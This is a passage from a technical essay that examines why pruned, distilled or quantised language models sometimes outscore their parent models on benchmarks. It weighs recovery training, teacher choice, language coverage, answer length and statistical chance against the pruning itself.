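At a larger scale, NVIDIA incidentally gave a parent some of the new training. Before Sreenivas and colleagues pruned Mistral NeMo 12B in 2024, they trained it on NVIDIA's data, because a teacher's probabilities are a poorer guide on text unlike the text it learned from. They call this step teacher correction. It used roughly 100 billion tokens according to the paper, and 127 billion according to a separate NVIDIA account. The parent's scores before and after this step allow a rough version of the calculation.

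| Benchmark | Observed gain | Change in the parent from the new data | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| MBPP | +1.2 | +5.3 | −4.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.1 | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| HumanEval | +12.4 | 0.0 | +12.4 |

The new data explains more than the whole gain on MMLU and MBPP, but none of it on GSM8K and HumanEval. The results on those last two benchmarks seem to favour the cut, but the pruned model also received far more of the new training than the parent and learned by distillation, so the remaining gain combines the effects of pruning, extra training and distillation.

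An earlier NVIDIA experiment offers some evidence that the training produces the gain. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to 8 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, drawn partly from the parent's pretraining data. The pruned model beat its parent on only two of nine benchmarks, GSM8K (51.3 to 48.5) and TruthfulQA (42.6 to 40.7). On HumanEval it scored 31.6 to the parent's 35.4. Across the two experiments, the large gain in programming appeared only when the recovery data came from a different company than the parent. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and new data alone cannot explain why the corrected teacher did not also improve on HumanEval.

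### Mistral's three smaller models

Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, which beat its parent on MATH, comes from a process that the company calls cascade distillation. It starts from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. Prune the model to 14 billion parameters by halving the width of its feed-forward blocks. The number of layers and the size of the vectors stay the same.
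2. Train the smaller model by distillation on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Prune the result to 8 billion parameters, this time also removing layers and narrowing the vectors, and train it in the same way. Then do the same again at 3 billion.

At each size, Mistral further distils a copy of the model on passages of up to 262,144 tokens to produce the finished base model. Mistral Small 3.1 remains the teacher throughout. To narrow the vectors, Mistral rotates them so that most of their variation falls along a few directions, then keeps those directions, rather than simply deleting channels. Liu and colleagues describe the whole process as a form of continued pretraining of the parent, with pruning along the way.

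Their comparison with the parent includes these results:

| Benchmark | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| NaturalQS (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
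| MMMU (questions with images) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics in images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter model has lost about seven-eighths of its parent's parameters and still beats it by 4.3 points on MATH. It seems unlikely that so many of the parent's parameters were hurting its performance in mathematics. That explanation is even less likely because the three smaller models' MATH scores fall with each further cut, from 67.6 to 62.6 to 60.1, even though the smaller models are derived from the larger ones and have been through more rounds of training. Scores rise only between the parent and the 14-billion-parameter model, where the new training begins.

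The losses also fit this explanation. TriviaQA and NaturalQS test isolated facts, which a model has to store one by one, and scores on both drop steadily as models shrink. Training on mathematical text can improve methods that apply to many problems, but it will not teach a model who wrote a particular novel. A training mixture with more mathematics and science than the parent's should therefore raise scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond but leave the losses in factual recall.

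MathVista fits this view less well, because it also tests mathematics, yet the 14-billion-parameter model lost 7.7 points on it. Mistral kept the parent's image encoder but replaced the component that connects it to the language model, training a new one for each model size. That replacement may explain part of the loss.

The gain could also have a cause other than new text. Mistral trained on the KL divergence alone, so the student was trained to match its teacher's predictions on each passage. More mathematical passages would make the student a closer copy of its teacher in mathematics, which does not obviously explain a lead of almost 12 points.

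The choice of teacher might explain it. Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with different teachers, comparing the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 with versions that had been through post-training, the instruction and reasoning training that follows pretraining. The post-trained teachers produced much better results in mathematics and programming, slightly better results on images, and almost no change on MMLU or TriviaQA. This closely resembles the pattern in the table. If the released models learned from a post-trained teacher, they may have beaten the base parent on MATH while still scoring below the model they were copying. *Ministral 3* names Mistral Small 3.1 as their teacher but does not make clear which version.

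A stronger teacher did not help in general. Distilling from the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 gave worse results at this stage than distilling from Mistral Small 3.1.

Under both explanations, the gain comes from the training, but the evidence for them is indirect. Liu and colleagues do not train the intact 24-billion-parameter model on the same text with the same teacher. If that model also reached 67.6 on MATH after such training, the cut would have contributed nothing to the gain. They also do not report how much mathematics the mixture contained, or what the 14-billion-parameter model scored immediately after the cut.

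### A second round of distillation

Ryskulov and colleagues at Multiverse Computing made a 60-billion-parameter model from GPT-OSS 120B and distilled it twice, using the original model as the teacher both times. They did this first at 16-bit precision and again during the conversion to 4 bits, and they call the second pass quantisation-aware healing.

The 4-bit model matched or beat the 16-bit one on seven benchmarks. It gained 7.4 points on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, and 5.6 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It also gained 2.7 on the programming test Aider and 2.3 on τ²-bench, which tests the use of software tools. It scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks, losing 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

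Storing weights in fewer bits discards information, and Ryskulov and colleagues report a substantial drop in accuracy when they converted the model without further training. They attribute the improvement to the second pass of distillation and say it does not show that 4-bit numbers are superior. The second pass was short, with 400 steps of 64 sequences each, or about 0.8 billion tokens at the maximum sequence length.

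The researchers do not report the obvious control, which would be to give the 16-bit model the same 400 steps. They do discuss another missing baseline, a 4-bit student that learns from the 16-bit, 60-billion-parameter model instead of from the parent. They expect it to do worse because compression would already have damaged its teacher, and they call it the "single most valuable experiment to add". It would show how much the choice of teacher matters, but not whether the 16-bit model could have improved as much.

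Another of their experiments shows that the kind of recovery training can strongly affect the result. They used two methods to train 4-bit versions of a 9-billion-parameter model cut from GPT-OSS 20B. With distillation, the average score on three benchmarks peaked at 54.9 after about 100 steps and stayed within about two points of that until step 1,200. With ordinary training, the average peaked at 54.6 after about 700 steps and then fell to roughly 36.

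Publicity for the larger model made it unclear which models were being compared. Ryskulov and colleagues titled their blog post "Quantization-Aware Healing: a compressed, 4-bit model that outperforms its full-precision original". The "original" is the 16-bit model with 60 billion parameters. It cannot be OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, because OpenAI released most of that model's weights in 4 bits, but many readers would assume it was. In Taiwan, 林 (2026), in *AI 模型參數減半更智慧 Multiverse Computing 新技術提升效能*, drew on an article from the news site Decrypt and reported that the smaller model had beaten the original, full-size model on seven of nine tests. That is wrong, because the only lead over the 120-billion-parameter parent that the researchers describe is half a point on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, which they treat as a tie.

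HyperNova 60B, the version the company released publicly, had training beyond the process in the paper. Multiverse Computing's *HyperNova 60B 2605*, the page for the later of two releases, gives scores on 11 benchmarks for both releases and the parent. The table shows six of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parent, 120B | Release 2602 | Release 2605 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 62.75 | 51.53 | 68.68 |
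| IFBench (following instructions) | 67.01 | 59.40 | 66.57 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.64 | 65.56 | 71.92 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.64 | 74.25 | 76.77 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.50 | 7.28 | 14.97 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 24.24 | 12.12 | 15.91 |

The later release trails the parent on 10 of the 11 benchmarks but leads by 6 points on LiveCodeBench, where the earlier release trailed by 11. Both releases have 60 billion parameters, and Multiverse Computing describes the later one as an improved version of the earlier one. The lead therefore seems to come from work the company did after halving the model, most likely further training.

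### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

NVIDIA has pruned the same parent less severely, and its version does beat the parent on average. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) describe this model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*. They removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from later layers, which left about 73% of the parent's parameters. They also limited 8 of the 18 full-attention layers, which cover all the preceding text, to the most recent 8,192 tokens.

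The pruned model then had two stages of training that the parent did not have. The first was distillation on 84 billion tokens. The parent generated both the answers and the target probabilities, so this stage offered little that the parent lacked. The second was reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems, which could teach the model something new.

Users can set GPT-OSS models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes before it answers. The table gives average accuracy on NVIDIA's eight benchmarks, with and without RULER, a test of retrieval from very long texts. The last column gives the average answer length in tokens on the seven benchmarks other than RULER. Both models are in the configuration NVIDIA chose for final use, which stores the data that attention keeps about earlier tokens at 8-bit precision.

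| Effort | Model | Eight benchmarks | Without RULER | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Parent | 58.2 | 60.0 | 13,050 |
| High | Pruned | 58.7 | 59.1 | 14,280 |
| Medium | Parent | 52.9 | 54.0 | 3,050 |
| Medium | Pruned | 54.9 | 55.1 | 4,790 |
| Low | Parent | 44.7 | 44.3 | 1,350 |
| Low | Pruned | 48.4 | 47.3 | 1,730 |

Without RULER, the pruned model no longer leads at high effort but trails the parent by about one point. Its advantage on RULER may come from a changed setting in how the model encodes token positions, rather than from pruning or training. Bercovich and colleagues changed the setting to improve retrieval from long texts, and they note that the parent might also benefit from the change. On AA-LCR, the other long-text test, the pruned model scored lower than the parent at every effort level.

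Without RULER, the pruned model still leads at low and medium effort, but it also writes longer answers. The parent's accuracy without RULER rises from 44.3 to 54.0 to 60.0 as its answers grow from 1,350 to 3,050 to 13,050 tokens. Interpolating between these points on a logarithmic scale of length gives an estimate of how the parent would score if its answers were as long as the pruned model's. At 1,730 tokens, the pruned model's length at low effort, the parent would score about 47.3, the same as the pruned model. At 4,790 tokens, the pruned model's length at medium effort, it would score about 55.9, slightly above the pruned model. The estimate is crude, because the effort setting may change more than answer length, but it suggests that length could account for the whole lead.

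The extra length came mainly from reinforcement learning, not from the cut. After distillation but before reinforcement learning, the pruned model's answers averaged 3,200 tokens at medium effort, close to the parent's 3,050. Bercovich and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two versions. One was trained only at high effort and became more accurate, but its answers at that setting grew to 21,560 tokens. The other was trained at all effort levels and produced only 9,960 tokens at high effort, but was less accurate. NVIDIA averaged the two versions' weights to produce the final model.

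Longer answers do not always bring higher accuracy. Bercovich and colleagues also tested the version of HyperNova 60B available in February 2026. At high effort, its answers were longer than the parent's, averaging 17,090 tokens compared with 12,700, but its score was lower, at 51.9 compared with 59.2.

### Different cuts, similar results

If recovery training largely determines the final score, the choice of which parts to remove should matter less as training goes on. Muralidharan and colleagues observed this after training on only 1.8 billion tokens. They cut Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion parameters in four ways and measured the KL divergence from the parent before and after training.

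| Parts removed | Divergence after the cut | Divergence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward channels | 5.07 | 0.42 |
| The same, plus residual-stream channels | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| The same, plus residual-stream channels and layers | 5.35 | 0.38 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 |

A divergence of 5 is very large. It would arise if the teacher gave a probability of 100% to a token to which the student gave 0.7%. Training removed more than nine-tenths of the divergence in each case. The cut that did the least damage at first finished third out of four after training, so a score taken immediately after pruning can be a poor guide to the finished model.

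Tang and colleagues continued training for much longer. They started from a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for each token, and reduced it to 6 billion with about 1 billion active. They made nine versions, some by removing experts and some by merging them, and used several scores to choose the experts. After 400 billion tokens of further training, MMLU scores ranged only from 68.7 to 69.7 and MMLU-Pro scores from 42.1 to 44.1. The range was wider on GSM8K, from 70.7 to 74.3, and on the programming test EvalPlus, from 48.0 to 55.3, but no version was best on every test.

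Lasby and colleagues' argument against merging experts seems to matter less after this much training. With their own score for ranking experts, the version that removed experts reached 69.1 on MMLU, and two versions that merged them reached 69.7 and 69.3.

These results show that training can largely erase the differences between cuts. All nine versions shrank to the same size, so the comparison would not reveal any benefit or harm that pruning caused in all of them. The timing of the cuts also had some effect. In a separate experiment with 400 billion tokens in total, pruning in two stages, with training in between, led to a higher MMLU score than pruning all at once (77.4 against 75.9), but a lower score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (70.7 against 74.0).

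Heavy training after the cut does not guarantee that a pruned model will outperform its parent. Tang and colleagues cut Qwen3-Next from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion and trained the smaller model on 120 billion tokens. It averaged 73.5 on eight benchmarks when the training included distillation, and 70.0 with ordinary training alone. The parent averaged 82.7 and scored higher on all eight.

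The size of the cut cannot be the only reason, because Mistral's smallest model lost a larger share of its parent's parameters and still outscored it on MATH. A more likely reason is that the Qwen team was retraining one of its own recent models, which already scored 90.1 on GSM8K and may have already learned most of what the additional text could add. If training produces the gains, they should be largest where the recovery training offers something the parent's training lacked.

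### Gains that no training can explain

Some pruned models, such as those made with TALE and LASER, improve without any training, which is an objection to this view. Deus Experiments, which reports the gain on Terminal-Bench, also reports a small improvement from a further removal. In a model already reduced to 8.58% of its original file size for a classification task, setting 424 more rows of weights to zero raised the share of positive cases it detected from 98.33% to 98.67%. However, that comparison is with an earlier version of the pruned model rather than with its parent.

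Later training cannot explain any of these gains. But the cuts were small or made for a single task, whereas the commercial models lost between a quarter and seven-eighths of their parameters and had to remain useful for many purposes. Nemotron-4 diverged from its parent after pruning, which shows how badly cuts on this scale can disrupt a model. If removing parameters did improve such a model, the damage must have hidden the benefit until training repaired it.

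A benefit from pruning can survive later training, at least when the cut is small. On GSM8K-Hard, Naim and colleagues' pruned Llama kept about half of its lead after fine-tuning. Flouro and Chadwick's compressed model kept a slight advantage after the smaller of two cuts, but not after the larger. Mistral, Multiverse Computing and NVIDIA have not published a fully matched comparison of this kind for the models discussed here.

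## How language coverage changes the comparison

Many of the parent models discussed so far are multilingual, but most of the tests are in English. This could favour a pruned model. The parent may use some of its parameters for languages that the benchmark does not test, so engineers can remove those parameters without lowering the score. The training after pruning may also cover the tested language better than the parent's training did.

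Deleting a parameter that stores Swahili words adds no knowledge of English, so without further training, removing unused languages can raise the English score only if those languages were interfering, for instance by causing the model to answer in the wrong one. If the gain came instead from better coverage in the recovery training, the same training should also improve the unpruned parent.

### A pruned translator that beat its parent in one language

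Developers rarely point to language when explaining why a pruned model beat its parent. Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025) did so in *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference*, after entering the 2025 model-compression contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They removed up to half the layers of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and fine-tuned the pruned models on translated news, with separate models for Czech to German and English to Egyptian Arabic. The table gives scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

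| Model | Czech to German, news | English to Egyptian Arabic, news | English to Egyptian Arabic, WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 32 layers | 87.18 | 81.45 | 74.50 |
| 24 layers, fine-tuned | 85.70 | 85.74 | 76.86 |
| 20 layers, fine-tuned | 83.95 | 84.50 | 74.95 |
| 16 layers, fine-tuned | 79.39 | 82.10 | 68.70 |

Moslem and colleagues attribute the gain in Egyptian Arabic to the parent model's weak initial performance in that language pair. The Czech results support this explanation, because the Czech model was pruned by the same amount and fine-tuned a similar amount but performed worse than its parent.

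But the news scores probably overstate the gain. The team used GPT-4.1-Mini to turn Standard Arabic translations into Egyptian Arabic for both the training sentences and the 500 test sentences, so fine-tuning could teach a model GPT-4.1-Mini's style as well as the dialect. The team also used those 500 test sentences to choose which layers to remove. On WMT24++, a separate benchmark, the 24-layer model's lead falls from 4.3 points to 2.4, and the 16-layer model scores below the parent.

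Moslem and colleagues did not fine-tune the intact parent on the same sentences, so their explanation is plausible but untested. It is similarly unclear what explains Mistral's multilingual scores for its Ministral 3 models.

### What calibration in the target language preserves

If a multilingual model kept each language in its own set of weights, engineers could calibrate on German text, remove the other weights and keep a good German model. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how close current methods come to this. They used Wanda and SparseGPT to zero half the weights of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Aya 23 (8B and 35B) without retraining. They calibrated on one language at a time (Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish or Swahili).

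The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT. Better results mean lower perplexity and higher scores on MKQA, a test of factual recall.

| Test language | Perplexity: parent | English calibration | Same-language calibration | MKQA: parent | English calibration | Same-language calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.7 | 39.8 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| German | 10.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
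| Spanish | 12.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Chinese | 14.2 | 32.4 | 22.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Calibrating in the test language avoided about half or more of the rise in perplexity, but it preserved little factual recall outside Arabic. After pruning with German calibration data, the model's Arabic score on MKQA, a factual recall test, fell from 9.1 to 0.0, but its German score still fell from 27.0 to 10.3.

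On multiple-choice tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning, calibrating in the language of the test worked best in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23. That is well above the one in seven expected by chance, but far from reliable. Results from calibrating on several languages at once were similarly unpredictable.

To find out why, Kurz and colleagues split each layer's output into a part that varies with the language of the text and a part common to all languages. Calibrating in the target language reduced the damage to the language-specific part, but the damage to the common part was about the same whichever language they used, and was greatest in the middle layers. They suggest that knowledge and reasoning depend on this common part, which would explain why a pruned model can lose much of its knowledge and still predict German text well.

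Pruning's large apparent gain in English on Belebele, a reading test, probably arose because the unpruned model was failing to answer in the required form. The unpruned Llama 3 8B scored 42.1 in English, while the versions pruned with Wanda scored between 66.8 and 70.1. But the unpruned model scored 66.1 in German and 72.2 in Spanish on the same questions, and it is unlikely to read English worse than German.

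Calibration language also affects which whole layers a pruning method removes. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (Pandhare and Dhoka, 2026) applied the common rule of removing the layers whose output is most similar to their input. In three small models, late layers changed their input 21% to 56% more on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil text than on English text. English calibration therefore makes some late layers look more dispensable than they are.

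With six layers removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, English calibration raised perplexity in the three Indian languages by 89% on average. An equal mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi limited the rise to 31%. On Llama 3.2 1B with two layers removed, the same mixture helped with Hindi and Marathi, but perplexity on Tamil, which was not in the mixture, became 17.5 times as high as with English calibration.

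### Recovery training in another language

Recovery training in one language can improve a pruned model's performance in others. In *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning*, Wibowo, Song and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the remaining model with LoRA and distillation. Every recovery language they tried gave better results than no recovery, and even Swahili, which has little training text, brought gains of about 5%. The best recovery language was Japanese for Qwen and Indonesian for Llama, although neither language dominates pretraining data.

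This suggests that much of recovery training repairs functions that languages share. If it mainly taught vocabulary and grammar, Swahili text would do little to improve test scores in other languages. However, the 5% gain is relative to a pruned model without recovery training, so it does not show that any of these models outperformed the model it was cut from.

The benefit varies by language. *IteRABRe* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the recovery text was English. For Llama 3.1 8B, English scores rose by about 8% on three benchmarks, and scores in other languages rose by about 2% on average. Hindi and Urdu gained less than 1%, and Chinese did worse than with pruning alone. An English-only evaluation of that model would greatly overstate the recovery.

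### Models cut down to one translation direction

The 2026 WMT contest included more extreme specialists, which translate from English into a single language. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, made them from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) describes the method. The team runs translation prompts through the model, adds up the weight the router gives each expert, and removes the experts with the lowest totals. They keep more experts in layers where routing for the target language differs from routing for English, which are mostly near the start and end of the network.

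According to the model card *ESTS GPT-OSS English-to-Egyptian-Arabic Specialist (avg-k=22)*, the main Egyptian Arabic entry lost an average of 22 of the 32 experts in each layer. That left 7.8 billion of the parent's 20.9 billion parameters, and the team then trained the pruned model on about 10,000 translations. The smallest Chinese entry, described in *ESTS GPT-OSS English-to-Simplified-Chinese Specialist (avg-k=28)*, keeps exactly four experts in each layer. The model uses four experts for every token, so its router always selects all of them.

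The contest results do not show whether these specialists beat their parent, gpt-oss-20B, because they include no score for it. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, instead compare all the entries with Google's Gemma 3 12B. The main Egyptian Arabic specialist scored slightly better than Gemma on one automatic measure, COMET-Kiwi (62.0 against 61.5), and worse on another, MetricX (an error of 5.84 against 5.36). The best Chinese specialist scored 72.4 on COMET-Kiwi, against Gemma's 77.0.

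COMET-Kiwi and MetricX both score a translation without a human reference, and Gowda and colleagues warn that developers can game them. The two can also disagree about which model is better. In Egyptian Arabic, a pruned version of Gemma from the Spanish research centre Vicomtech beat the model it was cut from by 9 points on COMET-Kiwi but had a higher error on MetricX.

Martin and colleagues do compare related models with the parent, and these models perform worse. They calibrated a single pruning on German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic together, removed 22 experts per layer, and fine-tuned a separate model for each language. On xCOMET, which runs from 0 to 1, scores for translation from English fell by 0.012 for German and by 0.106 for Egyptian Arabic.

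Moslem and colleagues found the opposite for the same language pair, using a different parent, a smaller cut and 83,200 training sentences. A parent's weakness in a language is therefore not enough for the pruned model to outperform it, because the recovery training also has to supply what the parent lacked.

The tests without recovery training show little sign that unused experts interfere with translation. Removing up to about a fifth of the experts raised the average score from 0.883 to at most 0.887, measured on only 128 sentences per direction. Removing half lowered it to 0.864.

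The experts they kept were also largely the same for every language. When they removed three-quarters of the experts separately for each language, the sets kept for two languages overlapped by 0.74 on average (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either), against 0.16 for random choices. *Expert Calibration Lens for Pruning Mixture of Experts* (2026) also reports that calibration sets in different languages can lead to very similar cuts. The shared cut even worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not in the calibration data. These specialists seem to have lost mainly experts that matter for tasks other than translation, rather than experts for other languages.

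### Removing a language's vocabulary

Vocabulary pruning removes languages more directly. A model stores one row of numbers for each token it can read and one for each token it can write, though some models use the same row for both. Engineers can delete the rows for Thai or Cyrillic tokens and leave every layer intact.

If the remaining tokens still cover the input, the layers compute exactly what they did before. Only the final choice of token changes, because the model now divides all its probability among the tokens that remain:

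p′(v) = p(v) / Σₖ p(k)

Here p(v) is the parent's probability for a remaining token v, and the sum runs over all remaining tokens. Suppose the parent, while writing Korean, gives 0.45 to a Chinese token, 0.40 to the correct Korean token and 0.15 to other Korean tokens. The Chinese token is the most likely. Removing the Chinese tokens raises the correct token's probability to 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.

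The rule for choosing which tokens to keep affects whether the pruned model gets the same input as the original. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) recommends keeping every token whose characters all belong to the scripts of the chosen languages, along with Latin letters, digits, punctuation and special tokens. Text in those scripts then breaks into the same tokens as before. Removing rare tokens instead splits some words into smaller pieces. *Efficient Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Corpus-Driven Vocabulary Pruning* (2026) prunes more aggressively, keeping only the tokens that occur in a sample of English–Arabic text. This cuts vocabularies of over 128,000 tokens to between 10,000 and 26,000. The pruned models are then fine-tuned, so any gain could come from the training.

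Kim and Kim (2026), in *Optimizing Korean-Centric LLMs via Token Pruning*, tested removal by script on models from several families, with no retraining step. They compared each full vocabulary with an English–Korean version and an English–Korean–Chinese version. With only English and Korean left:

- Accuracy on three tests of Korean knowledge and language moved by less than 0.4 points for all 14 models tested.
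- Translation scores rose for 14 of 16 models. Most gains were under one point, but Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58.8 to 63.4 and Aya Expanse 8B from 69.6 to 75.0.
- Qwen3-4B's score for keeping to the right language rose from 88.8% to 99.2%.

These results are good evidence that unused languages can interfere with a model's output, but not that those languages were using up capacity the model needed for Korean, since every layer stayed the same. Blocking the same tokens in the intact parent should produce the same gains, so a user who wants better Korean output does not need a smaller model.

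Removing Chinese tokens sometimes lowered scores. After pruning, Qwen3-8B's score on KoMT-Bench, a Korean instruction-following test, fell from 8.43 to 7.71 without Chinese tokens and to 7.86 with them. Kim and Kim infer that Qwen models rely partly on Chinese when they reason. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen3-14B did better on both instruction tests without Chinese tokens than with them.

### Whether languages compete for capacity

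Researchers have long observed that a model trained on more languages tends to do worse in each one, which they call the curse of multilinguality. The traditional explanation is that the languages have to share a limited number of parameters. If so, a model for one language could be smaller than a multilingual model that performs equally well in that language.

DatologyAI's *ÜberWeb* argues that the losses come largely from poor training data. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of English and one other language, and varied the quality of the text. Better English text improved results in the other language in 12 of 13 cases, by an average of 3.9% relative to the baseline. Better text in the other language improved English results in 12 of 13 cases, by 1.2%. Curating each language with its own methods raised the non-English results by 16.9%.

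DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The experiments show that one language can benefit from better data in another, which would be surprising if languages only competed for space in the model. But they do not rule out a capacity limit. The main comparison varied the data rather than the number of parameters. Each model was also trained on only two languages and 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Competition for space may become serious only when a model has much more to store.

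Even if languages compete, they do so during training. A parent model that learned less German because it was also learning Thai will not get better at German when engineers remove the Thai. The pruned model would need more training on German, and the intact parent might benefit from that training just as much.

### Four scores for each language

To test the language explanation, developers would need to publish four scores for every language: the parent model's and the pruned model's, each before and after the same recovery training. The two most relevant translation experiments each lack at least one of these scores.

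| Experiment | Parent | Pruned, before recovery | Pruned, after recovery | Parent, same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moslem and colleagues: English to Egyptian Arabic, 24 layers (COMET) | 74.50 | not reported | 76.86 | not reported |
| Martin and colleagues: average of five languages, 22 experts removed per layer (xCOMET) | 0.942 | 0.859 | 0.904 | not reported |

Comparing a pruned model with the original requires scores for each language, because an average can hide gains and losses that offset each other. In *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024), pruning BLOOM-560m with Wanda raised its score on a reasoning test from 55.8% to 57.2% in Tamil but lowered it from 61.0% to 55.4% in Vietnamese, so a test in Tamil alone would have made the pruned model look better.

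## The view that the gain is chance, selection or answer format

The explanations so far, from harmful layers to better training data, apply if the pruned model has become better at what the test measures. Its score can also rise because the questions happened to suit it, because someone reported the best of many attempts, or because its answers were easier for the scoring program to read.

### How far luck can move a score

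A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model would answer a fraction p of all such questions correctly, and the test contains n of them, its score varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The score falls within one standard error of p about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error with every score. It also gives a version for clusters of questions that are not independent, such as several about one passage.

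On AIME 2025, the 4-bit model that Ryskulov and colleagues made from GPT-OSS 120B scored 76.3, and its 16-bit source scored 70.7. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain of 5.6 points amounts to 1.7 problems. The binomial standard errors of the scores are 7.8 and 8.3 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(7.8² + 8.3²) = 11.4 points, about twice the gain.

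Both scores are probably averages over repeated attempts, because one attempt at each of the 30 problems could give 70.0, 73.3 or 76.7 but nothing in between. Ten attempts per problem would fit both scores (212 and 229 correct answers out of 300). Ryskulov and colleagues do not describe any averaging, and they say that every number comes from a single run, which may mean a single training run.

Averaging removes only part of the error. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i in one attempt, and it makes k attempts at each problem, then

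SE² = [variance of pᵢ across problems + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k] / n.

More attempts at each problem reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of problems. With ten attempts, that randomness would contribute at most about 2.6 points to each score's standard error. The test would still contain only 30 problems, and a different 30 might favour the other model.

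Together, the results are slightly better evidence than any one of them alone. The 4-bit model matched or beat its source on seven of nine benchmarks, and nine tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 9% of the time.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the other gains in earlier sections, to show which ones chance could explain. It treats the two scores in each comparison as independent and assumes one attempt per question. The question counts for Terminal-Bench and GSM8K-Hard are estimates.

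| Comparison | Questions | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit over 16-bit model, AIME 2025 | 30 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Chantless version over full Qwen3.8-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| NVIDIA's 8B model over Mistral NeMo 12B, HumanEval | 164 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B pruned with TALE over its parent, GSM8K-Hard (repeat) | 89 | 22.0 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

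Luck could easily produce the first two gains, but it is a poor explanation for the last one and for Mistral's 11.8-point lead on MATH, which would be nearly four standard errors even on a test of 500 problems.

### Which score the parent gets

The score of the parent, GPT-OSS 120B, is uncertain too, and the choice of questions is only one reason. Ryskulov and colleagues give one set of scores for it in the main text of their paper and another in the appendix. The company's page for HyperNova 60B, the public release, gives a third.

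| Benchmark | 60B model, 4-bit | Parent, main text | Parent, appendix | Parent, release page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.66 | 62.75 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.4 | 69.0 | 72.73 | 74.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 78.0 | 79.47 | 79.64 |

On LiveCodeBench, the 60-billion-parameter model is half a point ahead of the first figure for its parent, 2.2 points behind the second and 3.8 points ahead of the third. The researchers do not explain the 2.7-point difference between their own two figures. All the LiveCodeBench scores in the appendix are multiples of 1/268, which suggests a test of 268 problems and a standard error of 2.9 points. A 2.7-point difference between two evaluations of the same model is therefore unremarkable, but it is five times the smaller model's half-point lead over the first figure.

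The later public release, which scored 68.68, would also lose its six-point lead over the parent if the parent's score were the appendix figure of 68.66. The evaluations may have used different settings, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A fair test would run both models with the same software, settings and questions.

### Counting the answers that change

When two models answer the same questions, much of the luck in their scores is shared, because an unusually hard set lowers both. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by counting only the questions that exactly one model gets right.

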